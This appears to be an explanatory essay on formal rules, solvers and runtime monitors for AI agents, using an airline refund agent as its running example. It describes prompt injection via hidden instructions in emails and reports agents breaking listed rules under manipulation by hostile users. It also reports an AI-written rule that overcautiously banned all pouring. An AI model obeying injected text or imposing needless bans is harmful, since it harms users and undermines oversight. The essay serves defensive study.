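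Acar and Goldweber call a rule sufficient if everything it allows is also allowed by the original policy, and necessary if it allows everything the policy allows. A gate has to be sufficient, or violations get through. It doesn't have to be necessary, but a gate that isn't will wrongly refuse some customers. The exact-word rule is neither sufficient nor necessary. For most customers it is much stricter than the original policy, although Hong and colleagues call it weaker.

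The airline might do better to add a "claim compensation" button to its app and let the tool pay only customers who have pressed it. The database would then record whether a customer "explicitly asks" for compensation. The agent could still talk a customer into pressing the button, so part of the original rule would remain unenforced.

### Translating policies automatically

Many companies have long policies, but few employ people who write formal logic. Acar and Goldweber note that Amazon's guidance for its cloud customers contains thousands of safety properties in ordinary language. Researchers have therefore turned to autoformalization, in which a language model translates text into logical formulas.

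*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes a commercial AWS system called Automated Reasoning checks. The system splits a policy document into passages. For each passage, a language model declares variables, such as whether a flight operated, and writes rules that connect them. The system then merges variables that mean the same thing and searches for contradictions. When a chatbot answers a customer, several language models translate the answer into the same variables, and a solver determines whether it follows from the rules.

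*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists familiar translation errors: misuse of the formal language, omitted parts of a sentence and formulas that fit only the common cases. In legal text, *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports that formulas remained incomplete or incorrect even when the model had instructions to state its assumptions, and that some contained assumptions with no basis in the source. It is hard to give a single error rate for two reasons. The field doesn't yet have a unified formulation of the task for first-order logic, the standard logic of objects and their properties, according to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026). Also, nobody has a correct formula to compare with for most policies.

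The AWS system's headline result is "99.4% soundness". An and colleagues use "soundness" to mean the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, rather than in its logical sense, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%. Over 1,689 decisions, their system approved 179 answers, of which 10 (about 6%) were wrong. It also recognised only 14.9% of the correct answers. An and colleagues defend this balance by arguing that a rejected answer can be revised or sent to a member of staff, whereas a wrong approval can do harm.

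Those results came from translations that no human had reviewed. An and colleagues also had people review the translation of Ryanair's refund policy. Before the review, the system wrongly approved 2 of 62 test answers and recognised 25% of the correct ones. After several person-hours of corrections, it approved no wrong answers and recognised 45.5% of the correct ones. That is encouraging, but only 18 of the answers should have been rejected, and a system that wrongly approved 15% of such answers would still have about a 5% chance of approving none of the 18. The reviewers had also run some of the tests while making their corrections, and only about a third were new.

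The airline's policy begins by denying refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and much later makes exceptions, for example for passengers who were denied boarding. The language model translated both passages as unconditional rules, which contradict each other when a passenger is denied boarding. The solver exposed this contradiction, which the reviewers then had to fix. The policy also offers a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether this includes passengers who waited and then flew, so somebody at the airline has to decide.

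### Checking a translation

One way to check whether a formula preserves a rule's meaning is to translate it back into English. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a language model translate a rule into logic, translate the formula back into English, and translate that English into logic again. A solver then tested whether the two formulas were equivalent. For 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, the formulas were equivalent in 44.7% to 67.1% of cases, depending on the model and the subject. When a model also diagnosed which step had lost the meaning and redid it, the rate rose to between 78.9% and 94.7%.

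Neither set of figures measures the accuracy of the translations. Even if the first translation was right, the two formulas may disagree because the intermediate English was bad. They may also agree when both are wrong, for instance if the first translation dropped a condition that the later steps could not recover. A separate model that compares the meaning of texts flagged about 16% of the rules whose formulas agreed as having drifted from the original, but that model is unreliable on legal language. Amrollahi and colleagues advise against using such translations in safety-critical systems without expert review.

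*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) reports much better results from a similar check. All 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine passed the round trip, as did 135 of 144 for a painkiller pump at the first attempt. The type of text probably explains most of the difference. The dialysis requirements are largely alarms and numerical limits, expressed in 85 agreed variables. Statutes, which refund policies resemble more closely, contain nested conditions and exceptions, and in Texas the round trip sometimes turned an exception into its opposite.

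People can also check the formulas by reading them. The AWS system translates each formula into English using fixed "if … then …" templates. A language model would write more natural sentences, but it might hide the mistake the reader is looking for.

A solver can also generate cases that the rules allow, so that staff can judge whether they would allow them. If the engineer had written "every segment" where she meant "any", the solver could have produced a refundable reservation whose outbound trip had been flown but whose return had not. People who can't read a formula can spot that mistake at once. The solver works out each result from the rules, so a surprising result means that the rules are wrong, not that a model made an error in interpreting the question.

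Comparing independent translations is a good way to find ambiguity. Hall and Eiers asked for five translations of each dialysis requirement and had a solver search for a situation where two of them differed. One requirement limits the dialysis fluid to a range of 33°C to 40°C. Some translations included the end points and others excluded them, so the solver returned 33°C as a point of disagreement. The method flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. A language model then rewrote each flagged requirement until all its translations matched. Agreement shows only that the new wording is clear, and a clinician still has to decide whether exactly 33°C is acceptable. The airline's 24-hour rule has the same ambiguity at exactly 24 hours.

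Settling such disagreements by majority vote can select an unsafe translation. Acar and Goldweber tested majority voting on 64 safety rules for Amazon's cloud, using real deployments to establish what each rule allows. For 44 rules, all the translations were equivalent. For 5 of the other 20, the most common translation was unsafe.

Acar and Goldweber also discuss another example, a rule that all methods of a web interface must have logging switched on. Four of ten translations amounted to "if the interface has any methods, each one has logging". Three others also required at least one method to exist. If no methods are configured, the first version is vacuously true, meaning that it is true because there is nothing for it to apply to. Amazon treats an interface with no logging as a violation, so the first version would have wrongly accepted an interface with no methods.

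The airline's rule has this weakness. "No segment of r has departed" is true of a reservation whose list of segments is empty because it failed to load, so the gate would approve the refund. The engineer should also require that the list is not empty.

Acar and Goldweber address this by ordering the translations from strict to loose. A language model starts with the strictest and moves to the next one only if it judges that the extra cases this allows still satisfy the policy. This method chose a safe translation in all 20 disputed cases, but it depends on the model's judgement. Of the 23 approved steps that a solver could check, one was wrong. In a larger trial, at least 3 of 152 choices were too loose.

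A solver can also find rules that never apply by checking whether each rule's trigger can occur. Each dialysis rule passed this check on its own. When the rules were checked together, however, the alarm for low venous pressure could never sound, because another requirement keeps that pressure well above the alarm's limit. Deleting the alarm would be unwise, since patients need it when the machine fails to keep the pressure up.

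These checks are better at finding rules that are too weak than rules that are too strong. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated Hong and colleagues' medical policy into Cedar, an AWS language for access rules, and automatically screened out vacuous and contradictory rules. They then tested the remaining rules on recorded runs of the medical agent. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. Many of these blocks may have been right, because the policy requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before any change. But Mondl and colleagues measured how much the rules blocked, not whether the agent could still do its job, so a rule against all changes would have scored 100%. They warn that developers switch off protections that interfere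 too much.

People still need to review translations that a language model has judged. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges catch obvious fabrication but miss subtle changes.

### Harms that nobody can define

A more basic objection is that the worst things an AI system might do can't be written as rules. Manipulation is an example. Whether "only two seats left at this price" informs a customer or pressures her depends on whether it is true, what she already believes, and perhaps why the agent brought it up. No check on the wording or the tool call captures that. The benchmark review fits this objection, since none of its 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents, such as those that operate a whole computer, has checkable rules that apply to every task.

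Hong and colleagues reply that companies can use narrow agents safely in many settings and still get practical value from them, whereas general-purpose agents remain too risky. A narrow agent has a fixed job and a few tools, so its owners can list what it must not do. All five benchmarks with general checkable rules are for narrow agents, but another 20 benchmarks for narrow agents have no such rules. Hong and colleagues see a missed opportunity, but their own experience suggests that the rules are harder to write than this implies. They planned to infer the missing rules from how these 20 benchmarks score their tasks, but gave up because the tasks often conflicted. In one benchmark for sales software, the agent should refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer is worth pursuing, yet in another task it should answer almost the same question. To list the rules, Hong and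 colleagues would have had to make decisions that the benchmark designers had never made.

Giving an agent a narrow task helps prevent manipulation because it allows a stricter rule that people can check. The airline can't define a manipulative sales pitch for travel insurance, but it can require that everything customers read about insurance comes from a text its lawyers have approved. The approved text could still be manipulative, but someone can review it once, before any customer sees it. However, the rule also stops the agent from answering unusual questions about the cover.

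The reply is therefore convincing for harm an agent does through its tools, and for the few topics where a company can accept scripted answers. It is much weaker for harm done in free conversation, which is most of what a general assistant offers and which even the airline's agent does to some extent.

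## Checking rules with a solver and enforcing them on an agent

The airline's engineer now has a rule precise enough to write in code: `cancel_reservation` must fail if any segment of the trip has departed. Before she relies on the code, she can use a solver to check that it does what she intended on every possible input. Then she has to install it where all the agent's tool calls must pass through it.

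### Searching for a counterexample

To test whether a statement holds for every input, a verifier negates it and has a solver search for an input that makes the negation true. Any such input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the statement holds.

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a framework that does this for rules in the Common Expression Language (CEL), which companies use for security policies. The framework translates each rule into a formula for Z3, an SMT solver. In one example, an engineer believes that every network request uses either a low port or a high one. (A port is a number that tells a computer which program a message is for.) She writes `request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80`, where `||` means "or". The check then has three steps:

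1. The verifier negates the statement, which gives "the port is at most 1024 and above 80".
2. The solver looks for a whole number that meets both conditions.
3. It finds 81, and the verifier reports "Violated" with 81 as the counterexample.

Every port from 81 to 1024 is a counterexample to the statement, including 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. That is 944 of the 65,536 possible ports, so a test of 100 random ports would miss the gap about 23% of the time. The solver can't miss it because it works with the two inequalities instead of testing ports one at a time.

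The framework can also compare two versions of a rule, which is useful when an AI agent has rewritten one. Google's example allows ports 80 and 443, but only in production (the live system). The original rule repeats the production condition for each port. An agent shortens it to `is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`. Because `&&` ("and") binds more tightly than `||` ("or"), the production condition now applies only to port 80. The solver searches for an input on which the two versions differ and finds a request on port 443 outside production. Both versions would have passed tests that used only production requests.

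For longer policies, an engineer can state an invariant, which is a result that must follow whenever certain assumptions hold. For example, one of Google's policies should refuse every request that has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator. But the solver finds that such a request can get through if it is for a privileged program in production, because the policy's first condition admits these programs without checking for approval. The airline's engineer could similarly assume that at least one segment has departed, assert that the result is a refusal, and repeat the check whenever a colleague or a coding agent edits the rule.

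These checks are practical partly because Google deliberately made CEL less than a full programming language, so a rule can't change stored data or run forever. A rule can still call a custom function that the verifier has no description of. If a possible violation depends on such a function, the verifier reports "Inconclusive" instead of raising what may be a false alarm. An engineer who puts the departure check in a function like `has_departed(r)` may therefore get only an inconclusive result. She would do better to pass the flight's status to the rule as plain data. For nested data, the framework searches only to a depth the user sets, so it can't rule out a violation further down.

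### A monitor with two states

A verified rule offers protection only if a program checks each action against it before the agent acts. The program can check some rules using only the tool call and the database, but for others it also needs to know what happened earlier. For example, under one rule from Hong and colleagues, the agent may not use any other tool until `authenticate_user` has succeeded.

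Engineers write rules about order in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Let *other* stand for running any tool except `authenticate_user`, and let *ok* stand for a successful authentication. The rule is then:

¬other W ok

Here ¬ means "not" and W means "weak until". The formula is true if no other tool runs before authentication succeeds. It is also true if authentication never succeeds and no other tool ever runs.

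A monitor for this formula needs two states. It starts in "locked", where it lets `authenticate_user` run and blocks everything else. When authentication succeeds, the monitor moves to "unlocked" and stays there for the rest of the conversation.

The engineer then adds two checks to `cancel_reservation`. The reservation must belong to the authenticated customer, and its list of segments must contain at least one segment and none that has departed. Suppose customer U17 owns reservation R1, whose outbound flight has left, and R3, which is unflown. R2 belongs to somebody else. The agent makes five calls:

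| Call | State before | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `cancel_reservation(R3)` | Locked | Block | Nobody has authenticated |
| 2. `authenticate_user(U17)` | Locked | Allow | It succeeds, so the monitor unlocks and stores "U17" |
| 3. `cancel_reservation(R2)` | Unlocked | Block | R2 has a different owner |
| 4. `cancel_reservation(R1)` | Unlocked | Block | One segment has departed |
| 5. `cancel_reservation(R3)` | Unlocked | Allow | U17 owns R3 and no segment has departed |

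Calls 1 and 5 are identical, and they get different results only because the monitor has changed state in between.

The ownership check in call 3 uses the ID that the monitor stored at authentication. In Hong and colleagues' version of the tool, the model supplies the customer's ID as an extra argument, and the tool compares it with the ticket owner's ID. This check catches an agent that has confused two customers. But if a customer talked the agent into entering the owner's ID, the call would pass unless the gate also compared that ID with the authenticated one.

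The gate also has to be the only route to the tool, a principle that security engineers call complete mediation. An agent with direct access to the database could bypass the gate. The departure check has to happen in the same database transaction as the cancellation, or the flight could leave after the check and before the refund.

### Why a gate can enforce "never" but not "eventually"

Fred Schneider, a computer scientist, showed around 2000 that a monitor of this kind can enforce only some rules. If it can only observe a system's steps and stop the next one, it can enforce safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, but not liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens.

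A run breaks a "never" rule at a specific step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The monitor can check each step before it runs and block the one that would break the rule. No single step breaks a rule like "every customer who is entitled to a refund eventually gets one". The refund might still come however long the customer has waited, so the monitor can never conclude that the agent has broken the rule. Blocking steps wouldn't produce a refund either.

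The authentication formula is a "never" rule because it uses the weak form of "until". The ordinary "until" of temporal logic would also require authentication to succeed at some point, which no gate can ensure, since the customer may have forgotten her password. But the weak form also allows a gate that blocks every call. Such a gate would satisfy every "never" rule about tool calls but be useless to the airline.

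A deadline turns an "eventually" rule into a "never" rule, because time runs out at a definite moment. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2026) does this with a traffic rule that requires a self-driving car to start moving within 100 control cycles, or ten seconds, when the light is green and nothing is in the way. The monitor starts a countdown, cancels it if the car moves, and enters a violation state if the countdown runs out, so the rule becomes "never enter the violation state".

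The monitor can now detect a missed deadline, but it can't prevent one by blocking tool calls, because time passes whether or not a call is blocked. It has to be able to act before the deadline. For example, if the airline promised an answer within ten minutes, the monitor could pass the customer to a member of staff after nine.

### Rules, labels and learned probabilities

Researchers have built several monitors for AI agents. They differ mainly in what the engineer has to supply, which may be rules about actions, labels on data, or a definition of danger together with records of past runs.

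Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for rules about actions. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. The airline's rule might look like this:

```
rule @no_cancel_after_departure
trigger cancel_reservation
check any_segment_departed
enforce stop
end
```

The system can stop the agent, ask the user for confirmation, run a prescribed action, or tell the language model which rule it is about to break and let it choose again. The last option doesn't guarantee that the rule will be followed, because the model still makes the decision. Checking the conditions takes about 1 to 3 milliseconds in runs that last 10 to 25 seconds.

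How much a rule guarantees depends on its condition. In the airline's rule, `any_segment_departed` reads a database field. An agent that writes and runs its own Python code needs conditions such as `is_destructive_cmd`, which have to recognise harmful code from its text. Wang, Poskitt and Sun gave such an agent 750 risky instructions and report that their rules caught over 90% of the unsafe executions. In their detailed results, the agent tried to run code 422 times and the rules flagged 333 of these programs (79%). The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw in question. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

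Rules written by a language model had larger gaps. The rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for a household robot missed about 29% of the hazardous cases. The model also turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

Rules about single actions help less against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in something it will read, such as an email. The resulting tool call may look ordinary. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use an older security technique in which data carries labels and results inherit the labels of the data that went into them. Their labels record whether the data's source is trusted and who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cy may read one document, and Ben, Cy and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cy may read a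 summary of both. A text with any untrusted part is labelled untrusted as a whole.

The system can't easily tell which part of a language model's input led to a particular call, so it gives the call the combined labels of the whole input. The gate then enforces two rules. Calls with serious consequences must be labeled trusted, and data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. As a result, a simple agent can no longer send money once it has read even one email from a stranger.

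Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, avoids some of these refusals by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. That model receives only a variable name, such as `#read_emails_0`, which it can pass to another tool without reading the contents. If the plan depends on what the emails contain, a second model with no tools reads them and can return an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A hidden instruction could still make that answer wrong, but a yes or no can't carry a new command to the planning model.

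The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with hidden attacks. An unprotected agent built on GPT-4o carried out 152 of the attacks. With the label checks on, no attack succeeded. The benchmark's scoring program counted three successes, but the researchers inspected them and found that the attackers had not got what they wanted.

For the airline, however, the method has two gaps. One is that the labels don't prevent leaks through the agent's choice of actions. If the agent books a wheelchair only after reading a confidential medical note, anyone who can see the booking can guess what was in the note. Preventing such leaks would essentially mean forbidding the agent from taking any publicly visible action once it has read anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

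They also treat the user as trusted. The airline can't, because the customer is the person most likely to want an improper refund. Labels could protect other passengers' data and block instructions hidden in an attached hospital letter, but the airline would still need the ownership and departure checks to stop improper requests from the customer herself.

AgentSpec and FIDES typically intervene when a forbidden action is about to run. For physical systems that can be too late, since a rule against collisions can't prevent a crash once the car is unable to brake in time. ProbGuard therefore combines a logical definition of danger with a learned estimate of how likely the agent is to reach it. For a household robot, the danger might be that the stove is on and the robot has been out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes. ProbGuard reduces each moment of past runs to a few true-or-false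 facts and counts how often one combination of facts follows another. It uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

A small example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose that when the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen, it turns the stove off half the time, which ends the task safely, and walks out half the time. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 0.8 and reaches the dangerous state with probability 0.2. Let k be the probability of ever reaching danger from the kitchen, and a the probability from outside. Then:

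- k = 0.5a
- a = 0.2 + 0.8k

Solving these gives a = 1/3 and k = 1/6. If the engineer requires at least a 70% chance of staying safe, the monitor does nothing while the robot is in the kitchen, where the chance is 83%. It intervenes when the robot leaves the kitchen and the chance falls to 67%.

The definition of danger is exact, but the probability is inferred from past runs and has the same weaknesses as any test record. ProbGuard used 30 runs per task, but calculates that the household model would need between 530 and 100,000 runs to estimate the risk to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. Even with that many runs, the estimate could be wrong if the chosen facts left out something that affects what the robot does next.

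The threshold is also hard to set. In driving tests, a required safety level of 30% produced no false alarms, but in three of seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. A level of 70% gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning but raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

All three monitors reduced harm in tests, at very different costs in completed tasks:

| Monitor and test | Harm without it | Harm with it | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
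|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | 0–79% of hazardous tasks, by category | 0% | 59% | 54% |
| FIDES, AgentDojo | 152 attacks | 0 attacks | 84% | 50% |
| ProbGuard, household robot, warns the model | 41% of runs | 14% | 59% | 48% |
| ProbGuard, household robot, stops the run | 41% of runs | 3% | 59% | 10% |

The AgentSpec completion rates are for safe tasks only, the FIDES rates are averages over four groups of tasks, and both ProbGuard rows use a required safety level of 90%. The tests are too different to rank the monitors, but the results suggest that the drop in completed tasks depends largely on how closely a check matches the harm it is meant to prevent. AgentSpec's rule about pouring blocks the robot only if the liquid would land on something it could damage. FIDES blocks a payment after the planning model has read any untrusted text, whether or not the text contains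 an attack, and many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that basic agent also has the label checks switched on.

Telling the model what is wrong also seems to reduce task completion less than stopping it does. ProbGuard's robot had fewer unsafe runs and completed more tasks with warnings at the 90% level than when the monitor stopped it at the 50% level, where 21% of runs were unsafe and 41% of tasks were completed.

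### Whether guardrails get in the way

Hong and colleagues tested whether narrow checks on tool calls make an agent less useful. They had found that 74% of the rules in three policies could be enforced in code, and they ran agents with and without symbolic guardrails for those rules. The guardrails for the medical policy covered only about two-thirds of its enforceable rules. The agents attempted 50 airline tasks, 100 tasks for a car's voice assistant and 300 tasks with medical records, while a language model simulated the user. GPT-5 was tested on all three sets, and GPT-4o on the airline tasks only. The agent's instructions included the full policy in every run, so the experiment measures the effect of enforcing rules that the agent had already been given.

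To count violations in the runs without guardrails, the researchers left the checks on but had them record bad calls instead of blocking them. When a check needed information that the original tool doesn't request, such as the customer's ID, the researchers paused the run and had the model repeat the call with the extra field. If the model couldn't fill it in, they counted the run as unsafe. Some of the violations may therefore be cases where information was missing but the agent did no harm.

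The medical agent also had two sets of tools without guardrails. One let it write its own web requests to the records system, and the other had eight specific tools. In another 50 medical tasks, the user tried to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule.

| Tasks | Model | Runs with a violation, no guardrails | Task success without guardrails | Task success with guardrails | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
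| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 0.59 | 0.72 | below 0.01 |
| Medical, specific tools | GPT-5 | 23% | 0.59 | 0.67 | below 0.01 |
| Medical, own web requests | GPT-5 | 39% | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Medical, hostile user, specific tools | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured | – |
| Medical, hostile user, own web requests | GPT-5 | 78% | not measured | not measured | – |

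The p-value is the probability of a difference in task success at least this large if the guardrails had no effect.

With guardrails, the violation rate was zero in every set of tasks. This result was guaranteed, because the guardrails block every call that breaks one of their rules, and the researchers used the same checks to define a violation. The rate would have been zero even if an engineer had written a rule wrongly. It also covers only the rules that the guardrails enforce, so the medical agent could still have offered an opinion on a diagnosis, and the airline agent could still have made up a fact about a connection. The car benchmark has a separate policy score, judged partly by a language model, which rose from 0.83 to 0.97. This is some independent evidence that the guardrails improved compliance.

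Task success rose in all five comparisons, but three of the increases were not statistically significant, and GPT-5's gain on the airline tasks amounts to one task out of 50. Hong and colleagues note that each benchmark run cost around $80, which limited how often they could repeat it, and that their tests may detect only large effects. Given these results, checks like these are unlikely to make agents much less useful, though a small loss on the airline tasks remains possible. The results are weaker evidence that guardrails generally make agents more successful.

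Hong and colleagues read records of the runs and suggest that the guardrails' error messages helped. When a guardrail blocks a call, it returns the reason, so the agent can try a permitted alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result. The scoring may also explain part of the gain. Some of the airline's simulated customers request refunds that the policy forbids, and the correct outcome in those cases is an unchanged database. A guardrail that blocks the refund helps produce that outcome even if the agent has misunderstood the policy.

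Even without guardrails, giving the medical agent specific tools reduced violations from 39% to 23% of ordinary runs and from 78% to 62% of runs with a hostile user. An agent with fewer possible actions has fewer ways to break a rule. But the agent still broke at least one rule in most runs with a hostile user, even though its instructions listed every rule.

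## Judging whether a guarantee holds in the real world

The airline's gate reads each segment's status from a database, so its guarantee covers the database, not the aircraft. The difference seldom matters for refunds, but an AI system that runs a power grid or orders DNA can cause harm that no database records. To prove that the system won't cause such harm, an engineer needs a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings that the proof takes as given. Supporters and critics of formal methods disagree most about whether anyone can write a good enough world model.

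### What guaranteed safe AI requires

The fullest plan for basing AI safety on proof is guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues defined in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. A guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce together:

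- The **world model** describes how the AI system affects the outside world, including what is uncertain about those effects.
- The **safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** establishes that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model, and provides evidence that others can audit.

The specification should reflect the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. If people disagree about what counts as harm, the verifier can work with several specifications at once. The hardest requirement to meet concerns the world model, which has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and should over-approximate those effects where feasible.

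The guarantee can take several forms, which differ in strength. For a heated tank that must stay below 50°C, they might look like this:

| Form of guarantee | Example | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The tank stays below 50°C for every input | Whether the world model is right |
| Sound bound on a probability | The chance of reaching 50°C this year is at most 1 in a million | Whether the world model is right, and whether the unlikely event happens |
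| Converging estimate | The bound is estimated at 1 in a million, and more computation would bring the estimate closer to a true bound | All of the above, and how far off the estimate is now |

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide such a guarantee, because testing alone can't justify high confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its protections within a day of its release. The paper also compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later cut failures to under 0.4% per decade. This comparison supports having a theory of what one builds more than it supports formal proof, which those engineers did not use.

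### Whether proof is the only path

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" in its subtitle. AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The abstract makes the narrower claim that provable safety is the only path which *guarantees* safe and controlled AGI. If only a proof counts as a guarantee, the narrower claim is true almost by definition. The subtitle's claim needs a further argument that people can't control a system without a proof.

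Omohundro expects powerful AI systems to search for every weakness in the world's software, hardware and institutions. Passing tests gives little protection against such attackers, but a proof can cover everything a stated class of attackers can do. He concludes that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely unsafe.

A capable attacker can also target the assumptions of the proof, as Omohundro concedes in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024). Mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but an adversary who tampers with the beams' manufacture can make those models wrong. Omohundro proposes modeling such vulnerabilities too, but this makes the model larger, and its users still have to decide when it is large enough.

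The 2024 paper, which Tegmark and Omohundro co-signed, is more cautious than their own paper. Goldhaber, another of its authors, quotes a passage saying that there may be other routes to a quantitative guarantee, such as extracting a readable policy from a trained network, and that it is an empirical question which route is easier. Even some people who fear the worst from AI reject the stronger claim. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky (2026) warns that humanity will get only one try at superintelligence, but he also remarks in a footnote, without arguing the point there, that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe even in principle.

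### A gatekeeper for a DNA synthesiser

Critics often begin with the fact that today's verifiers can't handle large language models, as Hatfield-Dodds (2024) does in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He is no enemy of the field, since he maintains Hypothesis, a tool with about a million users that tests whether programs keep stated properties. But Omohundro agrees with him about large models, and so does Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper and its most thorough defender. Their plans leave the model unproven and put a gatekeeper between it and the world:

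1. People write an exact specification of the task, including its safety limits.
2. The AI system produces a solution, together with a proof that the solution meets the specification.
3. The gatekeeper checks the proof and lets the solution through only if the proof is valid.

The airline's gate itself determines whether a call breaks a rule. A gatekeeper can handle outputs that are harder to judge, such as a program that will control a factory for a month, because the AI system has to find the proof and the gatekeeper only has to check it, which is much easier. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) puts the checking program at about 300 lines of Python. People have to trust this program, the specification and the world model, but not the AI system.

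Omohundro's example is a machine that makes DNA. Such machines cost a few thousand dollars, and he says that many suppliers sell them without any control over what they produce, although the full sequence of smallpox is public. He proposes that a biosafety board cryptographically sign each sequence it approves. A secure chip in the machine would check the signature before synthesis, and sensors would erase the chip's keys if someone opened the machine. The property to prove is that the machine never makes a sequence without a valid signature. In this simple case, the signature serves as the proof that comes with each output.

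Hatfield-Dodds had thought the proposal required the machine to verify that a sequence is safe for humans, which he said would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark never suggested that. The board judges whether a sequence is safe, and the proof covers only the lock on the machine. This makes the proposal much more feasible, but it also means the proposal achieves less. The machine will make a dangerous sequence if the board approves it by mistake, and any older machine without a lock will make it even without approval.

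Ammann defends a more ambitious version. She argues that we could rule out a virus infecting people without simulating a human body, by examining each of the virus's proteins together with each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus into a cell. She says this check is too hard for current capabilities. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts for the sake of caution. The specification still has a gap, because a virus that kills only wheat would pass.

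### How a rough model can support an exact proof

Ammann's virus check is an over-approximation. It treats every sequence that could enter a cell as dangerous, including some that aren't. A world model can over-approximate like this and still support a proof, as in the tank example.

Suppose an AI system controls the tank's heater. Nobody can calculate the temperature exactly, since it depends on the weather and on what is in the tank, so the engineer writes a model with an error band of *e* degrees:

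- With the heater on, the temperature rises by 2 ± *e* degrees per minute.
- With the heater off, it falls by 1 ± *e* degrees per minute.

The tank starts at 20°C. The AI system submits a controller that switches the heater on for the next minute only if the temperature is below 45°C. With *e* = 0.5, the engineer can prove that the temperature is below 47.5°C at the end of every minute:

1. If the heater was on, the minute began below 45°C. The temperature rose by at most 2.5 degrees, so it is still below 47.5°C.
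2. If the heater was off, the temperature fell by at least 0.5 degrees. If it was below 47.5°C before, it still is.

Every minute falls under one of these cases, so the engineer has proved, without predicting any temperatures, that the 50°C limit holds for as long as the tank runs.

Now suppose she is less sure of her measurements and sets *e* = 1.5. With the heater off, the temperature may change by −2.5 to +0.5 degrees per minute. In this model, the tank could warm by half a degree every minute and reach 50°C within an hour, so she can no longer prove the limit even for a controller that never switches the heater on. The wider band is still sound, because the real tank stays inside it, but it is too wide to prove anything useful. Formal-methods researchers call such a bound vacuous. The proof works for any *e* up to 1 and fails above that.

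A band that is too narrow is more dangerous. If *e* = 0.5 in the model but a stuck valve lets hot liquid into the real tank, the tank can overheat even though the theorem is correct.

The engineer therefore needs a reason to trust her band. If she bases it on 10,000 recorded minutes that all fell inside it, the rule of three still allows up to about 3 minutes in 10,000 to fall outside, or 158 minutes a year, even if the minutes are independent. A slightly warm minute would do no harm, because the proof leaves 2.5 degrees to spare, but she can't learn from her records how extreme an unseen minute might be. A physical law can give a firmer bound. For example, a heater of known power can add only a limited amount of heat per minute.

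Omohundro gives an example of a law that provides a permanent bound. A weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k* obeys the equation m·d²x/dt² = −kx, where *x* is its distance from the resting point. Under this equation, its total energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², never changes, where *v* is its speed. The first term can't be negative, so ½kx² can't exceed E, and the weight never moves further than √(2E/k) from the resting point. This bound holds indefinitely, whereas a step-by-step simulation of the movement would accumulate errors. Friction would only reduce the energy, so the bound would still hold, but somebody pushing the weight could add energy and break it.

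### Whether anyone can model the physical world

In a 2024 critique of these proposals, Andrew Dickson says he thinks the tank and the spring are exceptions. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that the threats that worry people most, such as engineered viruses, are too complex to model. When engineers calculate how likely a bridge is to fail, they treat the result as an estimate, often based on past failures.

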